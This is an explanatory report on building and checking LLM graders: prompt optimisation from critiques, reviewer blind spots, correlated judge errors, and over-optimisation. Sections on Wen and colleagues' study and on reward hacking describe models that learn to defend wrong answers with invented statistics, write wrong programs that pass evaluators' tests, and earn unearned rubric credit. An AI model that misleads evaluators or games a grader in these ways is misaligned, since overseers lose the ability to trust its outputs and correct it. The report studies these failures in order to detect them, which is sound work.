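Agrawal and colleagues note that human graders sometimes explain their ratings and that GEPA could use those explanations as feedback text, but their reported experiments didn't use any human critiques. For HotpotQA and HoVer, software listed the documents the system still had to find, and for IFBench, the rules the answer had met or broken. The maths problems came with answer keys, so scoring them didn't need a reviewer either.

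The closest test of human critiques is Kong and colleagues' Netflix experiment, where people's reasons clearly helped on one of three criteria. But the experiment tested rewrites of the graders' instructions, not of the instructions for the system that wrote the messages.

In *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025), experts wrote down what they knew about causes and effects in their field before the prompt search began. For predicting the severity of road crashes, for example, they wrote that work zones make serious and fatal crashes more likely. A program then revised both the statements and the prompts, using model-written feedback on labelled cases.

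On tasks in public health, transport and human behaviour, this method's F1 scores were 7% to 13% higher than the best competing methods' scores. The result suggests that expert knowledge is a good starting point even when it is incomplete. It doesn't show how much an expert's comments on individual outputs would help. The evidence on that kind of feedback so far comes from comments written by models and software, so a team that relies on expert comments is extrapolating.

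### Text compared with scores alone

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of written feedback. An evaluator compares each new version with the best one so far, chooses between them and explains why. The rewriting model reads all the explanations it has received, including those about rejected versions.

Feedback Descent and GEPA performed about equally well at improving prompts. With GPT-4.1 mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6 across HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer and PUPA, and GEPA averaged 67.0. With Qwen3 8B, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 and GEPA 61.3.

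The direct comparison of text feedback with scores used molecules instead of prompts. A model repeatedly redesigned a molecule so that it would bind to one of six proteins and still be suitable as a drug. Software supplied the text feedback, which included the molecule's chemical properties, its simulated fit with the protein, and similar known compounds. Higher scores are better.

| What the model received | Average score |
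|---|---|
| The verdict and the right text | 9.91 |
| Only the verdict on which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Nothing, with many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Text about other molecules | 7.81 |

The right text did 1.74 points better than the verdict alone. One protein accounts for much of that gap, but the other five still average 1.1 points. Text about the wrong molecules did worse than no text, so the benefit didn't come just from giving the model more text.

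The explanations still helped when some of them were unreliable. On three of the proteins, shuffling half the explanations lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and shuffling all of them lowered scores by 1.2 to 4.0 points. These figures are noisy, since on two of these proteins the model did worse with a quarter of the explanations shuffled than with half.

A similar pattern appears in *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model's weights using written reflections on its attempts. On a set of competition problems, the trained model scored 73.3% with reflections that matched the task, 66.5% with mismatched ones and 65.8% with none. But neither experiment optimised a prompt, and the main experiments that optimised one with wrong feedback had a different result.

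### Wrong answers that did no harm

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, reasoned that if feedback really worked like a gradient, wrong feedback should make a prompt worse. They tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

- GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions at expert level.
- Web of Lies has puzzles about who is lying. The model has to give a verdict on three people, and occasionally the right verdict is "unknown".
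- Multistep Arithmetic has calculations with invented operations.

The starting prompts were simple, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." In each of ten rounds, Claude saw three training questions with its own answers and the supposedly correct ones, then rewrote the prompt. In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. The wrong answers were the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and the true number plus a random integer from −10 to 10 in Multistep Arithmetic. In other runs, the researchers left out the correct answers.

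They also varied how the program accepted a rewrite. In "naive" runs, it adopted every new prompt without testing it. In "validated" runs, it wrote three candidates in each round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 other questions. They did 30 naive runs and 5 validated runs of each kind.

Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value was about 0.20, above the threshold of 0.0125. Twelve more comparisons, in which a model critic wrote the feedback, gave the same result.

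A finding of "no significant loss" is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to detect a loss. Each naive comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between runs), but only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect half that size. Each validated comparison had a 12% chance of detecting the large effect, so those runs provide almost no evidence on their own. The naive runs make a large loss unlikely on these tasks, but they can't rule out a modest one. The weak validated results are a particular drawback for product teams, because few would adopt every rewrite without testing it.

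Feedback did help in several ways:

- In the naive runs on Web of Lies, leaving out the correct answers made the final prompts significantly worse.
- Rewriting with feedback beat simply asking Claude to improve the prompt in the naive runs on Web of Lies, and in both kinds of run on Multistep Arithmetic.
- In one exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic, using wrong answers for validation as well as for feedback lowered accuracy (p = 0.024).

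The last result may have occurred because wrong answers do little harm when used only to suggest changes, but more when used to choose which changes to keep. However, the result comes from five runs of each kind, and the other two datasets showed no such effect.

Melcer and colleagues think most of the gains came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers short enough to finish, and not giving up with "unknown". For example, one successful Web of Lies prompt came from a mistaken critique. Claude had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, and the model critic replied that all three were telling the truth, although the clues didn't determine whether one of them was. This led to a new instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers. The instruction is false, but it raised accuracy because Claude answers "unknown" far too often and is usually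 wrong when it does.

In another test, they ran the loop for 100 rounds on the same 30 training questions. Accuracy on those questions rose and then levelled off, and when the training answers were consistently wrong, the model didn't learn them. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, describe TextGrad as highly prone to overfitting and say it produces prompts that focus on the details of individual cases. The difference may depend on the task and the models, so a team can't assume that its own optimiser won't be affected by bad examples.

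### When the content should matter

A wrong answer can still contain useful information. If someone changes 3/8 to 5/8 in an answer key, the model can learn from it to give fractions instead of decimals. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by learning such conventions about the form of an answer, which it would also have learned from most wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues kept the basic formatting instructions fixed, but Claude could still learn from their wrong answers what kind of response the task required.

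The wrong answers in Melcer and colleagues' experiment also had no useful pattern. Adding 7 to one total and subtracting 3 from another doesn't suggest a rule for a prompt. A reviewer's mistakes are often more consistent. If Carter wrote in every relevant critique that "per hour" calls for six hours of data, the rewriting model would have a clear rule to copy, and the right rule would never appear. The results are therefore reassuring about occasional slips, but much less so about a reviewer who consistently applies the wrong standard.

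A model may also be able to correct for a wrong verdict if it has other evidence. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) flips 20%, 40% or 60% of the outside verdicts on a system's conversations. Feedback on individual turns, which doesn't depend on those verdicts, partly makes up for the errors. Similarly, a rewriting model should be able to correct for a critique that says a query "has no time range" when it can see that the query has one, but it can't check a claim about company policy this way.

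This suggests that a developer can judge whether a critique's content will matter by asking whether the rewriting model could have come up with the advice unaided. Any capable model can supply "Check your arithmetic", but not Carter's ten-hour minimum or a company's rule about certified views.

All three of Melcer and colleagues' tasks have answers that anyone could work out or look up without knowing a particular company's rules. The molecule experiment is closer to Carter's situation, because the model couldn't predict the simulation's results. This difference could explain why wrong feedback hurt in one experiment and not in the other. Nobody has tested this by giving a prompt optimiser true and false versions of the same local rules.

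### A control with shuffled critiques

A team can find out whether its own critiques are helping by running the same optimiser on four kinds of feedback:

| Version | What the rewriting model reads |
|---|---|
| Real critiques | Each output with its own label and critique |
| Shuffled critiques | Each output with its own label and the critique of another output that has the same label |
| Labels only | Each output with its label |
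| No cases | Only the current prompt and a request to improve it |

The original prompt, models, validation cases and budget should be the same throughout. Critiques should be shuffled only among queries with the same label. Otherwise, a query marked bad could be paired with a critique that praises it, and that contradiction would itself confuse the rewriting model. The team then compares the final prompts on held-out requests.

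If real and shuffled critiques do equally well, and both beat the original prompt, the gain probably came from general advice or from the search itself. If real critiques do better than shuffled ones, it mattered that each critique was paired with the output it described. If shuffled critiques do worse than labels alone, as in the molecule experiment, mismatched critiques are harmful.

Shuffling is an imperfect control because the rewriting model can still read Carter's ten-hour rule beside the wrong query and may add it to the prompt. So even if real and shuffled critiques lead to equally good prompts, the content may still have been useful. To check, the team can add a version with false rules, changing ten hours to six and `trace.trace_id` to the wrong column. If the resulting prompts do just as well on requests that depend on those rules, either the critiques aren't influencing the rewrite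 or the acceptance test is removing the false rules. The team should be able to tell which by reading the final prompts.

The judge also has to be independent of the critiques being tested, so a grader built from Carter's records won't work. Carter would be a better judge, reading a random sample of outputs without knowing which version produced each one.

One run of each version isn't enough, because the same optimiser can produce a good prompt on one run and a poor one on the next. A team needs around 20 runs each of the real and shuffled versions to have about an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of the kind Melcer and colleagues looked for, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's runs for six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, or about $14 per benchmark. At that price, 40 runs would cost about $570, not counting Carter's time.

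The number of held-out requests matters too. Suppose two prompts give different verdicts on 50 of 200 requests, and the prompt from the real critiques is right on 30 of those and wrong on 20. It leads by five percentage points, but 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time. A real difference is easier to see when looking only at requests that depend on a local rule, where Carter's critiques should help.

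If the real critiques show no advantage even there, the team can stop asking Carter to write detailed comments for the optimiser. His time would be better spent labelling more validation cases, because every rewrite has to pass validation, whatever its source.

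## How a grader copies its reviewers' errors

Agreement scores, held-out sets and a prompt optimiser's validation cases all use the reviewer's labels as the correct answers, so they can't reveal a defect that the reviewer missed.

Labels can miss a defect for four reasons:

| Source of error | Example in Query Assistant | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can't see the defect | The query reads a column that stopped receiving data last week, and nothing on the reviewer's screen shows this | A "good" label and a critique that doesn't mention the problem |
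| The reviewer doesn't count it as a defect | The query searches 60 days of data to answer a question about today, which the reviewer considers harmless | A "good" label and perhaps a remark about the dates |
| A surface feature sways the reviewer | A long query with many filters looks thorough, but one filter is wrong | A "good" label and praise for the query |
| The reviewer never saw this kind of case | Nobody sampled any requests in Japanese | Nothing |

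A blind spot is a mistake only if Honeycomb or its users would object once they knew what had been missed. Honeycomb might be happy to accept a slow search, for example.

### From the record into the grader

If the grader's prompt contains whole records, a faulty query that a reviewer labeled "good" becomes an example of what to accept. Systems that retrieve similar cases, such as MemAlign, are most likely to show the grader that example when a new query has the same fault.

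A model that derives grading rules from critiques can use only what the critiques mention, so it won't write a rule for a defect the reviewers missed. It may also write a harmful rule when reviewers praise a surface feature. For example, if a reviewer praises one query that looks thorough, the model could write the rule "prefer queries with detailed filters", and the grader would then apply it to every query.

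Training can also remove knowledge the model already had. If the grader detects the dead column during training and answers "bad", it gets no reward because the label is "good", and training makes such verdicts less likely.

When nobody sampled a kind of case, the grader has to rely on the model's general knowledge or stretch the nearest rule to fit. The agreement score can't show whether its verdicts on Japanese requests are right, because the test set has no Japanese requests either. Even when the test set includes a kind of case, a high overall score can hide poor performance on it. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models with high overall accuracy on riddles were still weak on particular cultures.

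### What a critique exposes

A written critique lets a colleague check the reviewer's reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that defended a wrong answer with invented statistics. The human evaluator approved the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". From this critique, a colleague can see that the evaluator relied on the statistics and can check them.

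The colleague can't spot an omission from the critique alone, because a critique that doesn't mention the dates reads the same whether or not the reviewer looked at them. The colleague can only find out by reviewing the query again. Reviewers can help by noting what they did and didn't check ("grouping and columns, not dates"), but they can't list a problem they have never thought of.

The influence of a surface feature may not show in a written critique either, because reviewers don't always know what swayed them. A reviewer who trusts an answer for its confident tone may sincerely write that it is accurate.

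### A better grader with a lower score

Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are defective. The reviewer catches 24 of them and rejects no good outputs. One grader copies the reviewer's labels exactly. Another catches the same 24 and 12 more, and also rejects no good outputs.

| | Copying grader | Better grader |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Defects missed | 16 | 4 |
| Verdicts that are really correct | 84% | 96% |
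| Agreement with the reviewer | 100% | 88% |

A team that tunes for agreement will choose the copying grader. If it starts with the better one, the 12 extra catches will look like false alarms, and the team will naturally add an instruction to prevent them. Each round of tuning raises the grader's agreement score but makes the grader worse.

A much weaker grader can also score 88%. A grader that catches only 18 of the 24 defects the reviewer marked and rejects six outputs the reviewer labeled good also disagrees with the reviewer 12 times, but only 72% of its verdicts are correct. Kappa doesn't reliably distinguish the two graders, because it also measures agreement with the reviewer's labels. Testing on new held-out records doesn't either if the same reviewer labels them.

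Correcting the reported failure rate makes it less accurate here. The better grader marks 36% of outputs as failures, which is close to the true 40%. Measured against the reviewer's labels, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 64/76, or 84%. With these figures, the standard formula changes 36% to 24%, which is the share of outputs the reviewer marked as failures.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) report a real case of this kind. They collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided the answers into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked which sections contained factual errors, and so did GPT-5. Medical experts and fact-checkers then examined a pool of sections, most of which had received conflicting verdicts in the first round.

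The human annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339 sections, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of them. GPT-5's precision against those labels was 2%, so almost everything it flagged looked like a false alarm. Its precision was 90% once the experts' decisions replaced the disputed labels. It caught 71% of the errors by the medical experts' standard and 80% by the fact-checkers', while individual annotators caught only 20–21%.

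These figures somewhat overstate GPT-5's performance, because its own flags helped decide which sections the experts examined. New runs of GPT-5 and Gemini, whose flags weren't used in that selection, had lower precision and caught fewer errors, but they still caught far more than an individual annotator did.

### Defects that reviewers miss or forgive

OpenAI found a similar weakness in people it paid to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each case. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model OpenAI trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers.

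McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. So more time alone might not have helped much. The reviewers were typical of those whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, but better programmers might have beaten the models of the time.

The same researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. But the gap suggests that a second reviewer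 who is similar to the first misses much of what the first missed.

More recent work also finds overlooked errors in published research. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. They considered only 86 of those substantive, and a busy reviewer might reasonably have ignored many of the others.

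People also pass outputs that are mostly right. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if its source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels on four benchmarks follow that rule. They had five models score each sentence separately, as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then took both the minimum and the average of each summary's scores. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. The human labels followed the average more closely than the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

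A person then reread some summaries that humans had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. The flagged sentence was unsupported in 61 of 78 cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an automated checker can top a ranking based on agreement by averaging as people do, while a stricter checker may rank lower.

The labels can't show whether the annotators missed those sentences or saw them and forgave them. Critiques could show this, at least in part. If a reviewer writes "One date is wrong, but the summary is fine overall," the team learns that the reviewer isn't applying the strict rule and can decide whether to require it.

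Reviewers also raise false alarms, which the 100-output example leaves out. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions written by a model. Domain experts at the travel company trivago checked a sample and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. False alarms were more common with longer source texts, probably because workers marked a fact as invented when they couldn't find it quickly. A grader that copied these labels would learn to reject correct statements, and the better grader would disagree with the labels on some good outputs that it rightly passed.

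### Answers that sound right

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. The researchers instructed models to answer some requests cautiously and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The crowdworkers who judged the answers did not see these instructions. Some marked specific faults, such as factual errors, while others rated overall quality. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

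The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but this doesn't prove that the tone caused the higher ratings. The researchers knew what they were testing when they annotated the answers, so their error counts aren't a neutral standard.

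Wen and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from a reward that reflects human weaknesses. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They also saw the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, another ten evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

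| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

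The models' real accuracy hardly changed. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they hadn't become careless.

Three minutes is very little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the models were small by today's standards. An expert with more time would probably do better at the reading task. But OpenAI's contractors had no such limit and still missed bugs, so time pressure can't fully explain the reviewers' errors.

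Later studies show that people are still influenced by such cues. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels naming a comment's source swayed people's judgments of its reasoning more than language models' judgments. A team can remove the source cue by hiding which model or prompt produced each output, but it can't hide the tone of the text.

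### When a second grader makes the same mistakes

One precaution is to run another grader and trust the outputs that both it and the reviewer pass. The value of this check depends on whether the grader and the reviewer make different mistakes.

In the 100-output example, the reviewer passed 76 outputs, of which 60 (79%) were good. Suppose a second grader also catches 60% of defects, with no false alarms, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's. It would catch about 10 of the 16 defects that the reviewer missed, and about 90% of the outputs that passed both checks would be good. If it instead misses the same 16 defects, the figure stays at 79%, though the team would see two passes for each of these outputs in either case.

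Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this. If a shared bias makes judges equally likely to approve a right label and a wrong one, adding more judges provides no information, however many agree. A method that treats their votes as independent can still give the wrong label a probability near 1.

Language models do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

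*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Human annotators were more independent, at 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

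Choosing a different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasons. When three ordinary language-model graders judged the cases behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors, they repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did nearly the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from one developer. Upgrading both graders could therefore make them less useful as checks on each other.

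In these experiments, an "error" is a verdict that differs from the human label, and the label may itself be wrong or debatable. Where Rao and Callison-Burch could check whether human raters had agreed, the raters had disagreed on most of the confident errors. So some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models are right.

Models and people also find some of the same cases hard. In *CulturalRiddles*, two human annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers that two model graders disagreed about, 8.4 times the rate for answers the graders agreed on. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes earlier research by Wu and Aji in which people and model graders both rewarded good style and overlooked factual errors. A model grader may therefore miss the same errors as a reviewer who is swayed by polished prose.

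The overlap is far from complete, though. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when a team pools several reviewers' findings. All seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Models, like human critics, are worse at noticing missing information than at finding problems with what is on the page.

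### When a model can correct the reviewer

A grader has knowledge beyond what it learns from its reviewer. GPT-5 could find medical errors that the annotators had missed because it already had extensive medical knowledge. This is the best argument that a grader can be better than its reviewer, and it holds when the model can check the defect against general knowledge or the material it is given.

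A model can also check material that human reviewers skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of scientific papers and were impressed that some AI reviewers had read the papers' code. One expert said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find the problem. However, at least one expert checked an AI reviewer's claim with Claude Code, another AI tool, so some of the experts' confirmations may share the models' mistakes.

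General knowledge helps much less in judging what a particular team needs. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines 1,912 concerns that human reviewers raised about changes to files in which developers instruct coding agents. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole code repository reproduced 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of these concerns, and 6.9% combined. About a quarter of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of AI comments, which more often concerned formatting. These results suggest that AI reviewers would rarely supply a missing local rule such as Carter's ten-hour minimum. Their reviews may still have been useful, since the test gives no credit for valid concerns that only they raised.

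A reviewer's examples can also stop a model from using what it knows. Cecil and Freedman prompted GPT-5 to look for factual errors, without tuning it to match the first annotators' labels. Such tuning would have pushed it to stop reporting most of what it found. In Hassell and colleagues' experiment, a critique that argued for a wrong answer made GPT-5 fail puzzles it could otherwise solve. A team that wants a grader to catch more errors than its reviewer does should therefore run the model both with and without the reviewer's records and compare the verdicts.

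### Planting known defects

A team can measure what its reviewer misses by planting faults in good outputs and mixing them with the ordinary cases. Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%. If the reviewer also found 24 real defects, the true total is probably about 24 / 0.6 = 40. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 39% to 78%, which puts the total between 31 and 62.

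The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more planted errors when the errors were more blatant, so a team can get nearly any catch rate by changing how subtle the faults are. The bugs OpenAI's contractors inserted were harder for people to find than bugs ChatGPT produced naturally, and usually more serious.

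Very obvious faults test only whether reviewers are paying attention. Schmidtová and colleagues used two as checks, including a description of a Dubai hotel that promised views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed both. The models Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed an easy check, but o3-mini missed most of the subtler errors.

When planting faults, a team should delete things as well as change them, because omissions often go unnoticed. For Query Assistant, the team could remove a needed grouping from some correct queries and a filter from others. But it can plant only the faults it thinks of, so any blind spot the whole team shares will remain.

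### Different reviewers and model assistance

A reviewer with different expertise may see defects the first one can't. A database engineer would notice the dead column, and a support agent would know which results confuse customers. Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work independently also helps estimate how many defects both missed. If one finds 24 defects, the other finds 20, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. If the reviewers share blind spots, more of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be too low. With 16 in common, for example, it drops to 30.

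Experts may not search carefully. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals, students and AI researchers all missed most of the errors. Experts can also differ in their standards. The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on a disputed section only 73% of the time.

A model can help a reviewer search more thoroughly. OpenAI's contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it, and these critiques contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than those CriticGPT wrote alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones, so it mostly helped them find more of the faults that it could find itself.

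Reviewers who see a model's suggestions may adopt its mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found that workers' labels moved towards a model's suggestions, yet workers failed comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. A team therefore can't rule out this influence just because its reviewers are paying attention. If reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the model's suggestions, the team keeps evidence of what they would have missed without the model and of any correct judgments they dropped because of it.

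### Checking real outcomes

Some defects become clear when someone uses the output. If a customer asks for the slowest trace, gets a bare number and immediately rewrites the request, the query probably failed, even if a reviewer labeled it good. A team can also run software against tests that the reviewer didn't write. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study wrote two or three simple tests per program. The benchmark had 34 on average, and these exposed faults that the evaluators' tests had missed.

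Outcomes can also show which defects matter. Experts at trivago predicted the business effect of 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors. They judged that 32 would have no effect because nothing was wrong, 13 would have a low effect, 13 would have a medium effect, and two might lead to demands for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. Actual complaints could differ from these predictions.

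Users don't report every failure. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong average will probably use it and be satisfied. Outcome checks therefore work best for defects that interrupt the user, and poorly for the convincing errors that also fool reviewers.

### Settling disagreements by hand

When a grader and a reviewer disagree, the easiest response is to adjust the grader automatically. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a careful method for this called Bridge. It estimates how a grader's scores differ from human scores depending on features such as length or tone, then adjusts the grader's scores to match the human ones better. Bridge improved agreement for six graders on two benchmarks. But they point out that some of the differences may come from human biases. If reviewers trust confident answers too much, correcting for tone will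 make the grader overrate those answers too.

A team can avoid this by having an expert examine each disagreement. In the 100-output example, the better grader and the reviewer disagree on 12 outputs. An expert who reads those 12 will find that all are defective. The team can then correct the labels, which reduces the reviewer's misses from 16 to 4, and add the missing reasons to the critiques.

The last four defects are among the 64 outputs that both the reviewer and the grader passed, so looking only at disagreements misses them. A random check of 16 of those outputs has a 69% chance of finding at least one defect. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes such a check. Its annotators examined cases where at least one of two graders disagreed with the benchmark's label, along with a control sample where both graders agreed with it. The annotators couldn't see the labels or use language models for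 help.

Hiding the earlier verdicts matters because a persuasive comment can mislead even an expert. Cecil and Freedman had adjudicators judge each section before reading anyone's comments. The medical experts already saw a major error in 35% of these first judgments, so the comments can't explain all the errors they confirmed. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking a judge to approve an existing label and asking for a new one. Asking for a new label can reveal an error that repeated approval can't, provided the bias affects the two tasks differently.

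Adjudication still leaves some answers uncertain. When two medical experts judged the same disputed section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. Cecil and Freedman also tested a second medical dataset, where experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had found in sections labeled correct. A few of these errors concerned minor matters, such as the use of stirrups during a medical procedure, which the dataset's creators may not have meant to include. In such cases the team has to decide what the label should cover before it can tell whether the reviewer or the grader was wrong.

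## What happens when a system is optimised against the grader

A grader's remaining errors do little harm when a team uses it only to measure a system. If it wrongly passes one output in a hundred, the reported failure rate is about one percentage point too low. But an optimiser uses the same scores to select outputs or prompts, so it tends to keep those the grader overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

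### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose Query Assistant writes *n* queries for each request, and a grader scores them from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the highest score. Among the queries, 30% are good and score 8, and 69% have ordinary faults and score 4. The other 1% are also faulty, but in a way that looks thorough, so they score 10. If any score above 7 counts as a pass, this grader judges 99% of queries correctly.

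The grader picks an overrated query whenever the n candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It picks a good query with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

| Candidates (*n*) | Chosen query is good | Chosen query is overrated | Grader's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 73% | 4% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 8.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 39% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9.3 |
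| 300 | 5% | 95% | 9.9 |

Using the grader to choose among ten candidates improves real quality a great deal. With more than ten, real quality falls while the grader's score keeps rising, so the team can't tell from the score that it should stop.

A grader that gave only pass or fail would be safer here, because an overrated query could at best tie with a good one. But the problem returns when an optimiser compares whole prompts. A prompt that doesn't exploit the grader might produce good queries 85% of the time, while one that produced only overrated queries would pass every time.

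### The earlier work on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the stand-in's score. For picking the best of *n* outputs, that score followed

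*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if the score peaked when picking the best of 10 candidates, the whole gain would be gone when picking the best of about 740. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

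Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. The experiment can't show how people would have rated the outputs, because a model supplied the "true" scores.

### Measurements with rubric-based graders

A rubric spells out what the grader should reward, but a system can still exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to check its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models checked the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that had just begun to earn credit were rejected by the whole panel.

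| Training grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92% | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28% throughout |

The weak grader's agreement before training was a poor predictor of this. Agreement is measured across every criterion, including many easy ones, while training pushes the model towards answers that gain credit, whether or not they deserve it. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

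The strong grader had a different problem. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

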